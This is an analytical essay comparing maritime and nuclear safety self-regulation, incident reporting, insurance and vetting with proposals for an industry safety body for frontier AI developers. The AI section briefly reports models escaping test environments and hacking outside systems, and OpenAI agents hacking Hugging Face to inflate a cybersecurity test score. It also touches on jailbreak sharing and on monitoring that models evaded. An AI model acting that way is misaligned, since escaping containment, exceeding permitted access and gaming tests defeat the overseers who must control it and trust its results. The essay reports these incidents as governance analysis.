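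Minor accidents are probably more likely to be missing from the records, so neither study shows that companies concealed half of their serious ones. But INTERTANKO also estimates that 50 to 60 percent of deaths at sea result from personal accidents such as falls, which the commercial database does not record. These gaps affect regulation because IMO uses accident statistics to judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost. If the records omit half of all tanker fires, a measure against fires will seem to prevent only half as many as it would.

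### What managers and crews think of the Code

Shipping has become safer since the Code began. Annual losses fell from about 200 ships three decades ago to 26 in 2023, a record low, according to figures from the insurer Allianz in IMO's study. But reported serious casualties rose by 6 percent between 2014 and 2023, which could reflect more accidents, more ships or more honest reporting. Ships and navigation equipment also improved, and most researchers have been unable to say how much the Code contributed.

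Syamantak Bhattacharya (2012), in *The effectiveness of the ISM Code*, asked whether shipping had the working conditions that self-regulation needs, arguing that neither accident figures nor users' opinions could show whether the Code worked. In case studies of two tanker companies, managers said their safety systems were robust, but crews said that their own skill and experience kept them safe and that the written procedures were too general for their ships. The crews had little say in how the companies managed safety, which Bhattacharya blamed on insecure jobs and a lack of trust between crews and managers.

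His related paper, *Sociological factors influencing the practice of incident reporting*, drew on interviews, company documents and voyages on four ships, two from each of two companies. Both companies had policies on reporting incidents, but crews often did not follow them, mainly for fear of losing their jobs. Two companies cannot represent a whole industry, but a researcher who sails with a crew may hear things that an auditor does not.

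A larger survey had similar findings. Oltedal (2011), in *Safety culture and safety management within the Norwegian-controlled shipping industry*, sent 1,574 questionnaires to 83 tankers and dry cargo ships and received 1,262 back from 76 of them. Under-reporting was a problem. When companies did respond to reports, they tended to write another procedure or checklist and seldom looked at causes such as their own crewing policies. Oltedal and McArthur found that crews reported more often when they had more safety training, trusted one another and heard what had happened to earlier reports, and less often when they were under pressure to work efficiently. The survey cannot prove that feedback causes people to report, but feedback takes little effort to provide, and British railway workers also complain when they don't get it.

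The same problems appear in IMO's 2024 study. One seafarer wrote that when a report blames the office, "they will tell us to modify that report". An auditor said that some companies set a target of zero faults at inspections, so captains dispute every finding. The survey asked seafarers about problems, so it was bound to attract complaints, but auditors' records also show weaknesses. The Code's sections on analysing reports and reviewing the safety system together accounted for 26.4 percent of the faults that auditing organisations found at company level.

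### Forty hazards a month

Some companies have tried to overcome this reluctance by setting quotas. Yogendra Bhattacharya studied a company with more than 50 ships that required each ship to report at least 30 hazards and two or three near misses a month. A hazard here means a dangerous condition, such as a missing guard rail, even if nothing has happened yet. In 2017 the company raised the hazard quota to 40 and offered a financial reward to the ship that reported the most.

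| Yearly average per ship | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazards reported | 222 | 518 | 971 |
| Near misses reported | 28 | 30 | 32 |
| Incidents | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3.6 |

The quotas did produce reports. Georgoulis and Nikitakos, whom Bhattacharya cites, found an average of only nine near-miss reports per ship per year on 129 ships, whereas the company's average was within the 24 to 36 a year required by a quota of two or three a month, every year. This suggests that many crews were reporting as many near misses as the company demanded, regardless of how many had occurred.

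On one ship, a deck cadet (a trainee officer) reported all of the nearly 40 hazards on the deck department's list for one month, and none of the senior officers reported any. Mandatory reporting systems elsewhere have collected complaints about spilled coffee, rotten fruit and the lack of beef for dinner on Wednesdays, alongside reports of blocked emergency exits. Someone who has to find 40 hazards a month will naturally start with those that are easy to spot and embarrass nobody, and staff ashore then have to separate the serious reports from the trivial ones.

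Bhattacharya found no significant relationship in any year between the number of hazards or near misses a ship reported and its number of incidents. The reports may still have had a modest benefit that the study could not detect, since only 50 ships remained for each year after he removed outliers. Ships in poor condition may also have had both more hazards to report and more incidents, which would hide any benefit from reporting. Incidents fell by about a third between 2015 and 2017, but the company was replacing older ships at the time.

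The study shows that managers cannot judge a ship's safety by counting its reports. Yet many oil companies expect two to four near-miss reports a month from the tankers they hire. A tanker captain may therefore need to report near misses regularly to satisfy the customer and have a clean inspection to satisfy the employer. The easiest way to do both is to report trivial problems and leave out serious ones.

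### Pooling what companies already collect

Companies hold many more reports than the public schemes receive. The company with the quotas logged 1,844 near misses in 2017, about six times the number of reports that individuals sent to CHIRP's maritime programme in 2024/25.

Nordic companies have tried to combine their internal near-miss reports. The Swedish database Insjö, and later the Swedish-Finnish ForeSea, let companies contribute reports without revealing their names to other users. In the United States, the Maritime Administration sponsors SafeMTS, a voluntary programme in which companies send near-miss data to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics. Federal law protects the identity of those who supply the data, and the bureau publishes only combined findings. Companies have less to fear from the bureau than from the Coast Guard because it is a statistical agency and does not regulate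 ships.

Individual seafarers need less courage to contribute to these programmes than to MARS, because the company has already received the report and decides whether to share it. But the company can leave out whatever embarrasses it, and owners with the worst records have little reason to join.

Companies also record events differently. Yogendra Bhattacharya used data from only one company, partly because data from several would have been hard to compare without standard reporting procedures. An American industry standard, the *Standard Guide for Reporting and Recording of Near-Misses for Maritime Industry*, is meant to make reports consistent enough for the whole industry to use. Common definitions would help but would not remove the effect of quotas. If one company demands 40 hazard reports a month from each ship and another demands none, the first will look far more dangerous in a shared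 database, even if its ships are safer.

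## Insurers, classification societies and charterers as enforcers

Private enforcement is pressure on companies from insurers, customers or certifiers rather than the state. Nobody can make a shipowner act on a near-miss report from another company's ship, but an oil company can refuse to hire the owner's tanker, and an insurer can refuse to cover it. This pressure gives companies a reason to act on criticism from inspection bodies that have no legal powers, because the criticism can lose them a contract.

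Insurance can also make companies more careless, because someone else pays for part of the damage, an effect economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) argues that insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh this effect. Trout works for a company that insures AI systems, so he has an interest in the answer. He finds that nearly all the best-known successes involve mutuals, which are insurers owned by their customers. Members of a mutual pay for one another's losses, understand one another's work and can put pressure on those who are careless.

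### The nuclear industry's own insurer

American nuclear companies have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which covers damage to their plants. After the Three Mile Island accident, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) feared that a company might be unable to pay for cleaning up its own reactor. The NRC now requires at least $1.06 billion of cleanup insurance at each site, and according to its *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, only NEIL provides it.

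Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), the insurer that receives INPO's evaluations, can raise a plant's premium after a poor one. The higher premium alone is probably a weak incentive. NEIL charged the South Texas Project, a plant with two reactors, $4.785 million for a year under its *Primary Property and Decontamination Liability Insurance Policy* (2014). If a poor rating had raised that premium by a hypothetical fifth, it would have added less than $1 million, about a tenth of what a simple scram costs.

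Losing cover altogether would be far more serious, because the plant would no longer meet the NRC's requirement and could not easily find another insurer. NEIL's strongest leverage over a plant therefore comes from a federal rule. It is less clear how closely cover depends on INPO membership. INPO warned in 2007 that a suspended member would find insurance harder to get, but its 2025 account of suspension omits that warning.

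NEIL also gives its members a financial stake in one another's plants. After heavy losses it can demand extra premiums. For South Texas, these could have reached ten times the original premium, or $47.85 million. Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, could owe about $297 million in a year, according to *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its 2025 accounts. NEIL has never made such a demand. In good years it returns money to members. Constellation expected about $114 million for 2025, but a serious accident at another company's plant could eliminate that payment.

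### A bill for someone else's accident

A separate system covers harm to the public. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 limits how much nuclear companies can owe after an accident and makes them share the cost. Each site must have a $500 million policy from American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies. If the damage exceeds that amount, the owners of all large reactors pay the rest through "retrospective premiums", which fall due only after an accident.

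Owners pay the same amount for every reactor in the scheme, whichever plant had the accident. The regulation, in the eCFR, caps the payment at $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, of which an owner pays no more than $24.714 million in one year. A court can add a 5 percent surcharge.

Suppose an accident does $10 billion of damage to the public. The site's own policy would pay the first $500 million. The owners of 95 reactors would split the other $9.5 billion equally, at $100 million per reactor. The owner of a single reactor on the other side of the country would pay $24.714 million a year, with payments continuing into a fifth year. Constellation's holdings are equivalent to about 21 reactors, so it would owe about $2.1 billion.

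| | Owner of one reactor | Constellation |
|---|---|---|
| Share of a $10 billion accident | $100m | about $2.1bn |
| Most it could owe for one accident, with surcharge | $165.9m | about $3.5bn |
| Most it could owe for that accident in one year | $24.7m | $520m |

The Act makes reactor owners liable for part of the cost of a very large accident at another company's plant. If a measure like the one in the thirty-company example cut the yearly chance of such an accident by 0.001, it would save Constellation up to 0.001 × $3.5 billion, or $3.5 million a year on average. The owner of one reactor would save only about $166,000 a year. A large owner therefore has much more reason than a small one to support strict inspections of other companies.

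The owner of a well-run reactor pays the same retrospective premium as the owner of a badly run one, so these premiums do not reward care. American Nuclear Insurers' engineers do distinguish between plants. They inspect each one and can add a surcharge to the premium for the insurer's own cover. Trout reports that their ratings correlate with the NRC's findings and with an INPO safety index. But the average premium for this cover was only about $1.5 million per site in 2025, so the surcharge is unlikely to change how a company runs its plant.

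The insurers may be better at judging risk than at reducing it. Trout describes a 1981 study that inferred from their premiums a rate of one serious accident in every 400 reactor-years. The government's main estimate at the time was one in 20,000. A later study of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate. Insurers charge extra for uncertainty, though, so the premiums may have overstated the risk they expected.

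If an accident exhausts both layers of coverage, about $16.3 billion, Congress decides who pays the rest. Critics call this limit on liability a subsidy, while supporters say the Act guarantees victims quick and reliable compensation. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) notes that Fukushima caused more than $90 billion in damage to the public, and calculates that the American limit for a similar accident at three reactors would be $47.8 billion. The limit weakens the incentive to prevent the worst accidents, although an owner would still lose its plant. No American accident has come close to requiring the second layer. Three Mile Island, the most expensive so far, cost insurers about $71 million.

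Reactors below 100 megawatts are outside the second layer. Under current rules, their owners need at most $74 million of liability insurance, and the federal government covers further damage up to a total of $560 million. INPO tells start-ups that everyone in the industry shares the same fate, but a start-up with a single microreactor and the owners of large plants would currently pay nothing towards each other's accidents. The NRC has been studying higher cover for small reactors.

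### What a ship needs before it can work

A merchant ship depends on several private organisations, each of which can withhold something it needs:

| | Who inspects | Who sees the findings | What the ship can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification society | The society's surveyors | The owner and the flag state; others may ask for them | Its class certificate |
| Liability club | Surveyors the club appoints | The club and the owner | Insurance against other people's claims |
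| SIRE, for tankers | An inspector an oil company appoints | The ship's operator and companies with access to the database | A charter |
| RightShip, mainly for dry bulk | Inspectors RightShip employs or approves | The ship's operator and RightShip's customers | A charter |

Classification societies write technical rules for hulls and machinery. They check each ship during construction and then at regular intervals, with a thorough survey about every five years. The first society grew out of the London insurance market in the 18th century, when underwriters wanted to know which ships were sound. Today the shipowner chooses the society and pays it. Many flag states also rely on the societies for official inspections. The owner of a ship that loses its class will struggle to find insurance or cargo for it.

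Liability clubs are mutual insurers owned by shipowners, and they cover claims by third parties for harms such as injuries, lost cargo or pollution. The main clubs insure about 90 percent of the world's ocean-going tonnage and share the largest claims among themselves, so an owner helps to pay for accidents on other owners' ships, as a reactor owner does under Price-Anderson. A club can survey a ship if it doubts the ship's condition, and refuse cover until the owner repairs it. But thousands of owners share the cost of one accident, and most of them will never meet, so they have much less reason than NEIL's members to worry about any particular member.

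### How oil companies share inspections

A charterer, the company hiring a ship, may vet it first by checking its safety record and condition. Oil companies once vetted tankers separately, so several might inspect the same one. In 1993 their association, the Oil Companies International Marine Forum, started the Ship Inspection Report Programme (SIRE) so that they could share inspection results.

An oil company appoints an accredited inspector, who goes through a standard set of questions on board the ship. The ship's operator can comment on the findings and explain what it has corrected. The report and comments go into a database that other charterers, terminals and some public authorities can read.

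Each charterer considers a ship's SIRE report along with the ship's age, accident history, port inspections and management, then decides whether to accept the ship for a particular voyage. SIRE does not pass or fail ships, so two oil companies can read the same report and reach different decisions. This protects against one bad judgement but leaves owners unsure what standard they have to meet.

SIRE 2.0 replaced the original programme in September 2024. Owners knew most of the old questions and could prepare their crews for them. The new system selects questions for each inspection according to the ship and its history. Inspectors record their findings on a tablet during the inspection and assess how well the crew carry out tasks, as well as checking equipment and paperwork. These changes should make inspections harder to rehearse for, but large tanker accidents are now so rare that two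 years of results cannot show whether the new system has prevented any.

RightShip does a similar job for dry bulk carriers, which carry cargoes such as iron ore, coal and grain. The mining companies BHP and Rio Tinto founded it in 2001, and the commodity trader Cargill later became a co-owner. It scores each ship's safety from zero to five, requires inspections of older ships and advises charterers whether to use a ship.

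RightShip's owners are customers of the shipping industry, so it has less reason than a shipowners' club to be lenient. Unlike SIRE, it offers a judgement along with the information. This is convenient for a charterer without its own experts, but if RightShip misjudges a ship, many customers may repeat the error.

### The Erika: two checks that failed

On 11 December 1999 the tanker Erika was carrying 30,884 tonnes of heavy fuel oil from Dunkirk to Livorno when its hull began to fail in a storm in the Bay of Biscay. It broke in two and sank the next day. About 20,000 tonnes of oil leaked, according to gCaptain's *Total Loses Battle Over MV Erika Oil Spill* (2012), and damaged some 400 kilometres of the Brittany coast.

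The *Erika* was 24 years old, with a Maltese owner, a commercial manager in the Bahamas and a separate company in charge of maintenance and crew. The Italian classification society RINA had certified the ship, and the French oil company Total had accepted it for the voyage. Yet the president of the Paris Court of Appeal said it sank because of heavy corrosion, according to The Maritime Executive's *French Oil Company Guilty But Not Responsible for ERIKA oil Spill* (2011). Total argued that the owners and RINA were to blame.

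The French courts convicted Total as well as the owners' side and RINA. According to the CML CMI Database, a collection of maritime case summaries, the courts convicted Total because it did not correctly follow its own vetting procedures, which included time limits. A proper check would have shown that the Erika was unfit for the Atlantic in stormy weather. It would also have revealed a problem with the renewal of the ship's class certificate and other irregularities that should have made Total suspect something worse.

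The courts found it harder to decide whether Total had to compensate the victims. An international convention places liability for oil spills on the shipowner and protects the charterer unless the charterer acted recklessly, knowing that damage would probably result.

| Court | Total's criminal guilt | Total's duty to pay damages |
|---|---|---|
| Trial court, 2008 | Guilty | Yes. The convention's protection did not apply. |
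| Paris Court of Appeal, 2010 | Guilty, with a fine of €375,000 | No. Total was negligent but did not know that pollution was likely. |
| Cour de cassation (France's highest court), 2012 | Conviction upheld | Yes. Total had been reckless. |

The courts awarded €203.8 million in damages, including €4.3 million for harm to nature itself, according to IOPC Funds (2019), the international body that compensates victims of tanker spills. The damages were more than 500 times the fine, which was trivial for an oil company.

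The Erika case shows how a second check can add very little protection when each party relies on the other. A charterer may inspect a ship less carefully because it has a class certificate, and a surveyor may assume that a major oil company would not hire a dangerous ship. The case does not show that vetting is useless, since Total failed to carry out its own procedures.

### Do these checks reduce accidents?

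Large tanker spills fell from about 25 a year in the 1970s to about two a year in the 2010s, according to ITOPF, an organisation that advises on oil spills. Much of that decline came before SIRE began, as the average had already fallen to about nine a year in the 1980s. Double hulls, better navigation and stricter laws also contributed to the later decline.

In *Estimated incident cost savings in shipping due to inspections*, Knapp, Bijwaard and Heij (2011) estimated how much an inspection reduced a ship's chance of becoming a total loss, then put a money value on the reduction. They used data on half a million ship arrivals between 2002 and 2007, with records from American and Australian port authorities and three industry vetting programmes. They estimated that a port authority inspection saved an average of about $70,000 to $190,000, depending on the authority, and that industry inspections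 saved more, especially for tankers.

Both figures are far higher than the cost of an inspection. Median savings were smaller, at about $20,000 to $45,000 for port inspections, so much of the benefit came from a minority of risky ships. But owners who welcome vetting inspections may also spend more on maintenance, which would make the inspections look more effective than they are.

Yin, Kunreuther and White's *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (2011), a study of leaks from underground fuel tanks, avoids part of this problem. When one American state stopped paying for clean-ups and left tank owners to buy private insurance, leaks fell by more than 20 percent. Private insurers charged more for risky tanks, while the state fund had not. Because the owners did not choose the change, this is a better test than comparing careful owners with careless ones, although other conditions in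 the state may also have changed.

Trout cites this work and also finds studies in which insurance against frequent, minor pollution seems to have made companies less careful. It probably matters whether the insurer stands to lose enough to make inspections worthwhile. Unlike the tank owners, chemical companies under third-party certification were not charged directly for being bad risks.

### How owners get round the checks

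A shipowner who dislikes a strict classification society can move to another. The societies compete for fees, so each has a reason to be lenient. The Erika moved from the French society Bureau Veritas to RINA in 1998, although a change of society does not prove that an owner was looking for leniency. The leading societies now require a new society to obtain the ship's records from the old one and make sure the owner completes any overdue repairs. Port authorities also publish how often they detain ships classed by each society. Both measures make switching to find a lenient society less attractive, but the owner still chooses who inspects the ship.

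SIRE avoids this conflict because the oil company appoints the inspector. It has reduced duplicate inspections but not ended them. Many charterers want a report from the past six months or so, and some insist on their own inspection. A tanker's classification society, flag state, liability club and port authorities may also send inspectors, who may check much the same things. Each visit takes time from officers who are often already short of sleep.

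Another problem is that a bad report costs the owner money. If a tanker earns $30,000 a day and a poor inspection leaves it without work for 20 days, the owner loses $600,000. That is a strong reason to repair faults before the inspector arrives, but an equally strong reason to hide any that would take too long to repair. The outcome depends on how easy the fault is to find. An inspector will probably notice a broken lifeboat winch, but a SIRE inspection usually lasts about a day and is not designed to find corrosion deep inside a hull.

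The same conflict exists in the nuclear industry, because staff who speak frankly to INPO's evaluators may affect what their employer pays for insurance. It is probably less serious there because the premiums are small compared with the cost of a breakdown, and a large team that spends days at a plant is harder to fool than one inspector on a ship. It would become more serious if NEIL heavily penalized every poor rating. Confidential reporting schemes depend even more on frankness, so they have good reason not to share any of their reports with insurers and charterers.

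### Could liability discourage checking?

The judgment against Total may have given charterers a reason to check ships less. Total's vetting procedures helped the courts establish what the company should have known. A charterer that had never promised to inspect the ship would have left less evidence against itself and might have found it easier to argue that it was not reckless.

Oil companies showed little sign of drawing this conclusion, since they kept SIRE and later made it more demanding. A company that hires a tanker without vetting it still risks losing its cargo and its reputation, and a court might decide that the failure to vet was reckless. Charterers are more likely to respond by writing vaguer procedures, so that nobody can show they broke them. Lawmakers could prevent this by setting a minimum vetting standard and protecting charterers who meet it from claims for damages.

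## Whether frontier AI developers resemble nuclear operators

Frontier AI developers are the few companies that build AI models at or near the limit of current capability. In 2026 some of their models escaped from test environments and hacked outside systems. Researchers, insurers and some of the companies' own leaders want an industry body that would set standards and learn from its members' failures, as INPO does for nuclear plants.

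### Who wants an INPO for AI

The proposal closest to INPO is a mutual insurer for frontier developers, which Dattani (2026) suggests with Trout and Rune Kvist in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*. The insurer would put the companies' own money at risk, enforce standards, peer review incidents and pool safety research. All three writers have a stake in the idea, since Dattani and Kvist founded a company that insures AI systems and Trout works there.

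*Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) draws four lessons each from aviation and nuclear power, using regulatory documents, expert assessments, incident statistics and case histories. It concludes that voluntary safety initiatives can serve an important function in governing frontier AI, and makes five recommendations to industry consortia and two to national regulators. This modest conclusion is appropriate because nobody has shown how much of the improvement in American nuclear plants is due to INPO.

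The proposal with the most support among the companies is modeled instead on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Stockbrokers fund FINRA and generally have to join it, and it can fine them or bar them from the business under the supervision of a federal agency. Thomas (2026) proposed a similar body for AI in April 2026, and Google adopted the structure in June. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, published his own version in July. His version would begin with voluntary reviews of models before release, and these reviews could later become a condition of selling a model, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

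Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy note a Bloomberg report that the White House was reviewing a plan of this kind. Fortune (2026) reported that Sam Altman of OpenAI called Hassabis's proposal "thoughtful". By September OpenAI was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

The companies' leaders still disagree about how much power government should have. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency that can block a model's release, while Altman has proposed an international forum that certifies countries and companies. Gadinis (2026), in *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator under White House control.

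### How offshore oil copied INPO

The offshore oil industry has already tried to copy INPO. In January 2011 the national commission on the Deepwater Horizon disaster recommended that oil companies create an independent safety institute. Its auditors would include experts on loan from member companies, and it would share what they learned with the industry. The commission also suggested that companies report their audit scores to their boards and insurers.

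The commission recognised that oil companies differ from nuclear operators. Oil companies compete to find and extract oil, so they are reluctant to reveal their methods. They also vary more in size, from global corporations to small firms with a few wells. The commission's firmest condition was that the institute should operate separately from the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's main lobbying group.

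Within months the American Petroleum Institute founded the Center for Offshore Safety within its own organisation. The center writes guidance on managing safety, accredits the firms that audit offshore companies, and publishes figures on its members' incidents without naming the companies. Federal rules adopted in 2013 required operators to use accredited auditors, which gave the center's work some legal force. But companies can choose not to join and still operate, and the center does not grade companies in front of rival chief executives.

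The center's effect on accidents is hard to determine, partly because the government split up the old offshore regulator and tightened its rules at about the same time. But the center's history shows that an industry can adopt the less burdensome parts of INPO, such as guidance and pooled statistics, and leave out the independence and peer pressure. AI companies could do the same just as easily.

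### What AI developers already share

The nearest thing to a club is the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit body that leading developers founded in 2023. Its executive director, Meserole (2026), told Congress in June that it had six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 all its member firms signed a voluntary agreement to share three kinds of information:

- weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get round a model's safeguards)
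- threats, such as groups trying to steal or manipulate a model
- dangerous capabilities, such as helping to develop biological weapons or acting without human control.

Members may use the information only for safety and security, including testing models, improving safeguards and planning responses to incidents, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reports that members have exchanged collections of jailbreaks and used what they learned to strengthen their systems. The Forum has not published the number of exchanges or the changes that followed, so outsiders cannot verify this claim.

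Much of this information concerns outside attacks. A company can report a new jailbreak without admitting that its managers ignored a warning or its staff set up a test carelessly, whereas INPO's members have to report their own mistakes. The Forum also does not send inspectors to check whether members act on what they receive.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. Each gave the other access with some safeguards relaxed, and both published their results in August. Anthropic looked for behaviour such as flattering users, helping with misuse and undermining oversight. It found that two of OpenAI's general-purpose models, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, were more willing than its own models to cooperate with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, which avoided errors but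 made them less useful.

This was a real peer review, since each company had experts who knew what to look for and, as a competitor, an incentive to find problems. But it covered only the models, whereas an INPO team examines how a company is run. Neither AI company opened its offices or its incident records to the other.

In October 2026 METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning the pursuit of aims their developers did not intend. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the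 public evidence suggested.

The METR review is probably the best argument for confidential access, because a reader of the public report would have formed too favourable a view. It also shows that a company can invite criticism and let the critic publish it, which INPO's members rarely do. But Anthropic chose to take part, and a company with more to hide could decline.

The White House has asked for a broader commitment. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's xAI signed its Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document with "four layers of controls and auditing", which President Trump called "morally binding".

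*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies agreed to in December. By 31 December each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will aim to convene an independent board committee to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. None of the commitments requires a company to tell the others what its auditor finds.

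A separate pledge, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, dates from 9 November. Six countries, including France and Canada, signed it, as did ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. According to The Next Web, the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

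| Arrangement | What companies share | Who receives it | What happens to a company that refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities | Other members | No announced penalty |
| OpenAI–Anthropic tests | Access to models, then test results | Each other, then the public | Nothing |
| METR's review | Evidence about risk, some of it unpublished | METR, which publishes its conclusions | Nothing, though outsiders may become suspicious |
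| White House accord | Evidence for an audit | An auditor the company hires, and a committee of its board | No legal penalty, but perhaps trouble with the White House |
| Paris Call | Alerts about serious incidents | Other signatories | No announced penalty |

These arrangements cover parts of the first few steps in INPO's process, in which members report an event and others learn of it. No AI company has to carry out another company's recommendations, be reviewed by a team of its rivals' staff or explain a poor rating to its rivals' chief executives.

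### A small group with important outsiders

The small number of frontier AI developers favours a peer-sharing club. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a critique of an OpenAI policy paper, counts roughly five, while INPO has 22 members. The heads of five companies can meet in one room, and each would quickly notice if another stopped contributing.

A club that covers every American nuclear plant covers nearly all the nuclear risk in the country, but the same is not true of AI. The Frontier Model Forum lacks xAI and has no Chinese members, although Chinese companies make the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash were adopting these Chinese models, according to The Record.

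Flaws in open-weight models are also harder to correct. When INPO sends out a recommendation, each plant can change its equipment or procedures. A developer that discovers a dangerous flaw in a model on its own servers can restrict the model the same day, but it cannot recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. It can only publish a safer version, which users may not adopt.

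Soviet and American operators both joined WANO, which shows that operators from hostile countries can share safety information. But they were not competing for customers, and the Soviet Union had just had the industry's worst accident. The Frontier Model Forum may be moving away from such cooperation. The blog post *Frontier Model Forum* relays a Bloomberg report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed in April 2026 to use the Forum to help detect Chinese companies that copy their models. Chinese developers are unlikely to disclose their mistakes to a body that treats them as a threat. The Forum plans to include other frontier developers in its sharing, which could bring in xAI more easily than Chinese developers.

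### Would one company's accident hurt the others?

Nuclear operators accept INPO's inspections partly because a serious accident at one plant would hurt the whole industry. The US government's actions in the summer of 2026 are an early test of whether AI companies are in the same position.

On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice.

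This could be spillover, in that officials may have become more willing to restrain other companies after stopping one company's models. But GPT-5.6 was a very capable model, and an executive order in June had already called for government access to such models before release. OpenAI might have received the same request even if Anthropic's models had never caused concern. After Three Mile Island, by contrast, utilities with no connection to the plant lost value. Limits on an AI company whose own models had raised no concern would be stronger evidence of shared fate.

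The June action also shows how one company's trouble can help its rivals. For nearly three weeks, customers could not get Anthropic's best models but could buy from a competitor instead. A household cannot switch so easily from a damaged nuclear plant to another company's.

As an invented example, suppose an accident at one of five developers costs each of the other four $5 billion through new restrictions and lost public confidence, but also brings each of them $6 billion of business from customers who leave the company at fault. Each rival ends up $1 billion better off, so it has no financial reason to pay for inspections that would have prevented the accident.

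The events of September point more clearly to spillover. Many of the incidents that became public that month involved OpenAI's models, including leaked user images and a breach of an Australian government website. Basu describes the White House accord as Washington's response to a run of safety failures, yet it applied to all six signatories. So far, though, they have only had to hire an auditor and set up some committees. The shared burden could become much larger if Congress banned or paused advanced AI development after an accident.

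AI companies may also be exposed to one another in a way that nuclear operators are not, because one developer's model might attack another developer. In the most serious incident OpenAI has acknowledged, hundreds of its AI agents coordinated through a message board and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to improve their score on a cybersecurity test. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that this and later incidents led AI executives to call for slower development.

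### A regulator without settled rules

INPO can rely on the NRC to close a plant whose owner ignores other operators. Trout adds that the continuing threat of stricter regulation may be essential to keep companies committed to self-regulation. The government's treatment of Anthropic in June shows that the government can also act quickly and forcefully against an AI company.

However, the NRC helps INPO because nuclear companies can roughly predict what the NRC will do. They know the rules, and INPO's advice makes violations less likely. AI companies have little federal guidance. By early December 2026 Congress had passed none of its main proposals for regulating frontier AI. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework for testing models, according to The Information. An industry body cannot help its members meet requirements that nobody has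 explained to them, and joining one would not necessarily protect them from another withdrawal order.

Some states have clearer rules. Khan notes that California's frontier AI law, SB 53, is already in force with its own definitions and penalties. But OpenAI wants Congress to replace such state laws with a national framework, and Khan warns that Congress could override them before the federal system is ready. A peer-sharing club formed during that period would have even less support from a regulator than Japan's nuclear companies had before Fukushima.

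OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that a federal centre evaluate the most capable models before release. The centre could recommend changes but could not block a model, and if it missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. Publicity might embarrass a careless developer, but the evaluation would not give an industry safety body the backing that INPO gets from the NRC unless failing it led to a serious penalty. The agency Amodei proposes, which could stop a release, would be closer to the NRC's role.

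### Rivals over the product itself

AI developers compete on the models themselves, so in this respect they resemble reactor start-ups more than established nuclear operators. An honest account of why a model misbehaved may reveal how the company trained it, what it plans to release and how far ahead it is.

Developers have a very large financial incentive to keep such information private. According to Basu, Anthropic's leaked share prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, while OpenAI was reportedly seeking funds at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. The Frontier Model Forum's rule that members may use shared information only for safety is sensible but hard to police, because an engineer who learns how a competitor's model evaded its monitors may also learn something about building a more capable one.

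Competition can easily intrude on cooperation between AI developers. In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic published their tests of each other's models. That same month, Wired reported that Anthropic had cut off OpenAI's access to its models for breaking its terms of service, though Anthropic said it would still allow access for safety testing. The two companies therefore kept safety work separate from a commercial dispute, but they would find this harder if a safety finding threatened a major product launch.

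The fast pace of AI development makes the problem worse. A nuclear plant that shuts down for repairs can usually return to the same market a few months later, but an AI company that delays a model to investigate a near miss may find that a competitor has already released a better one. The company therefore has a reason to dismiss the event as unimportant, as managers at Davis-Besse did when a proper inspection would have delayed their restart.

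### What antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Swapping lists of jailbreaks is unlikely to break this rule. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that antitrust law should not prevent properly designed sharing of cyber threat information. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* reports that the Frontier Model Forum and its members' lawyers still spent a year defining what they could share.

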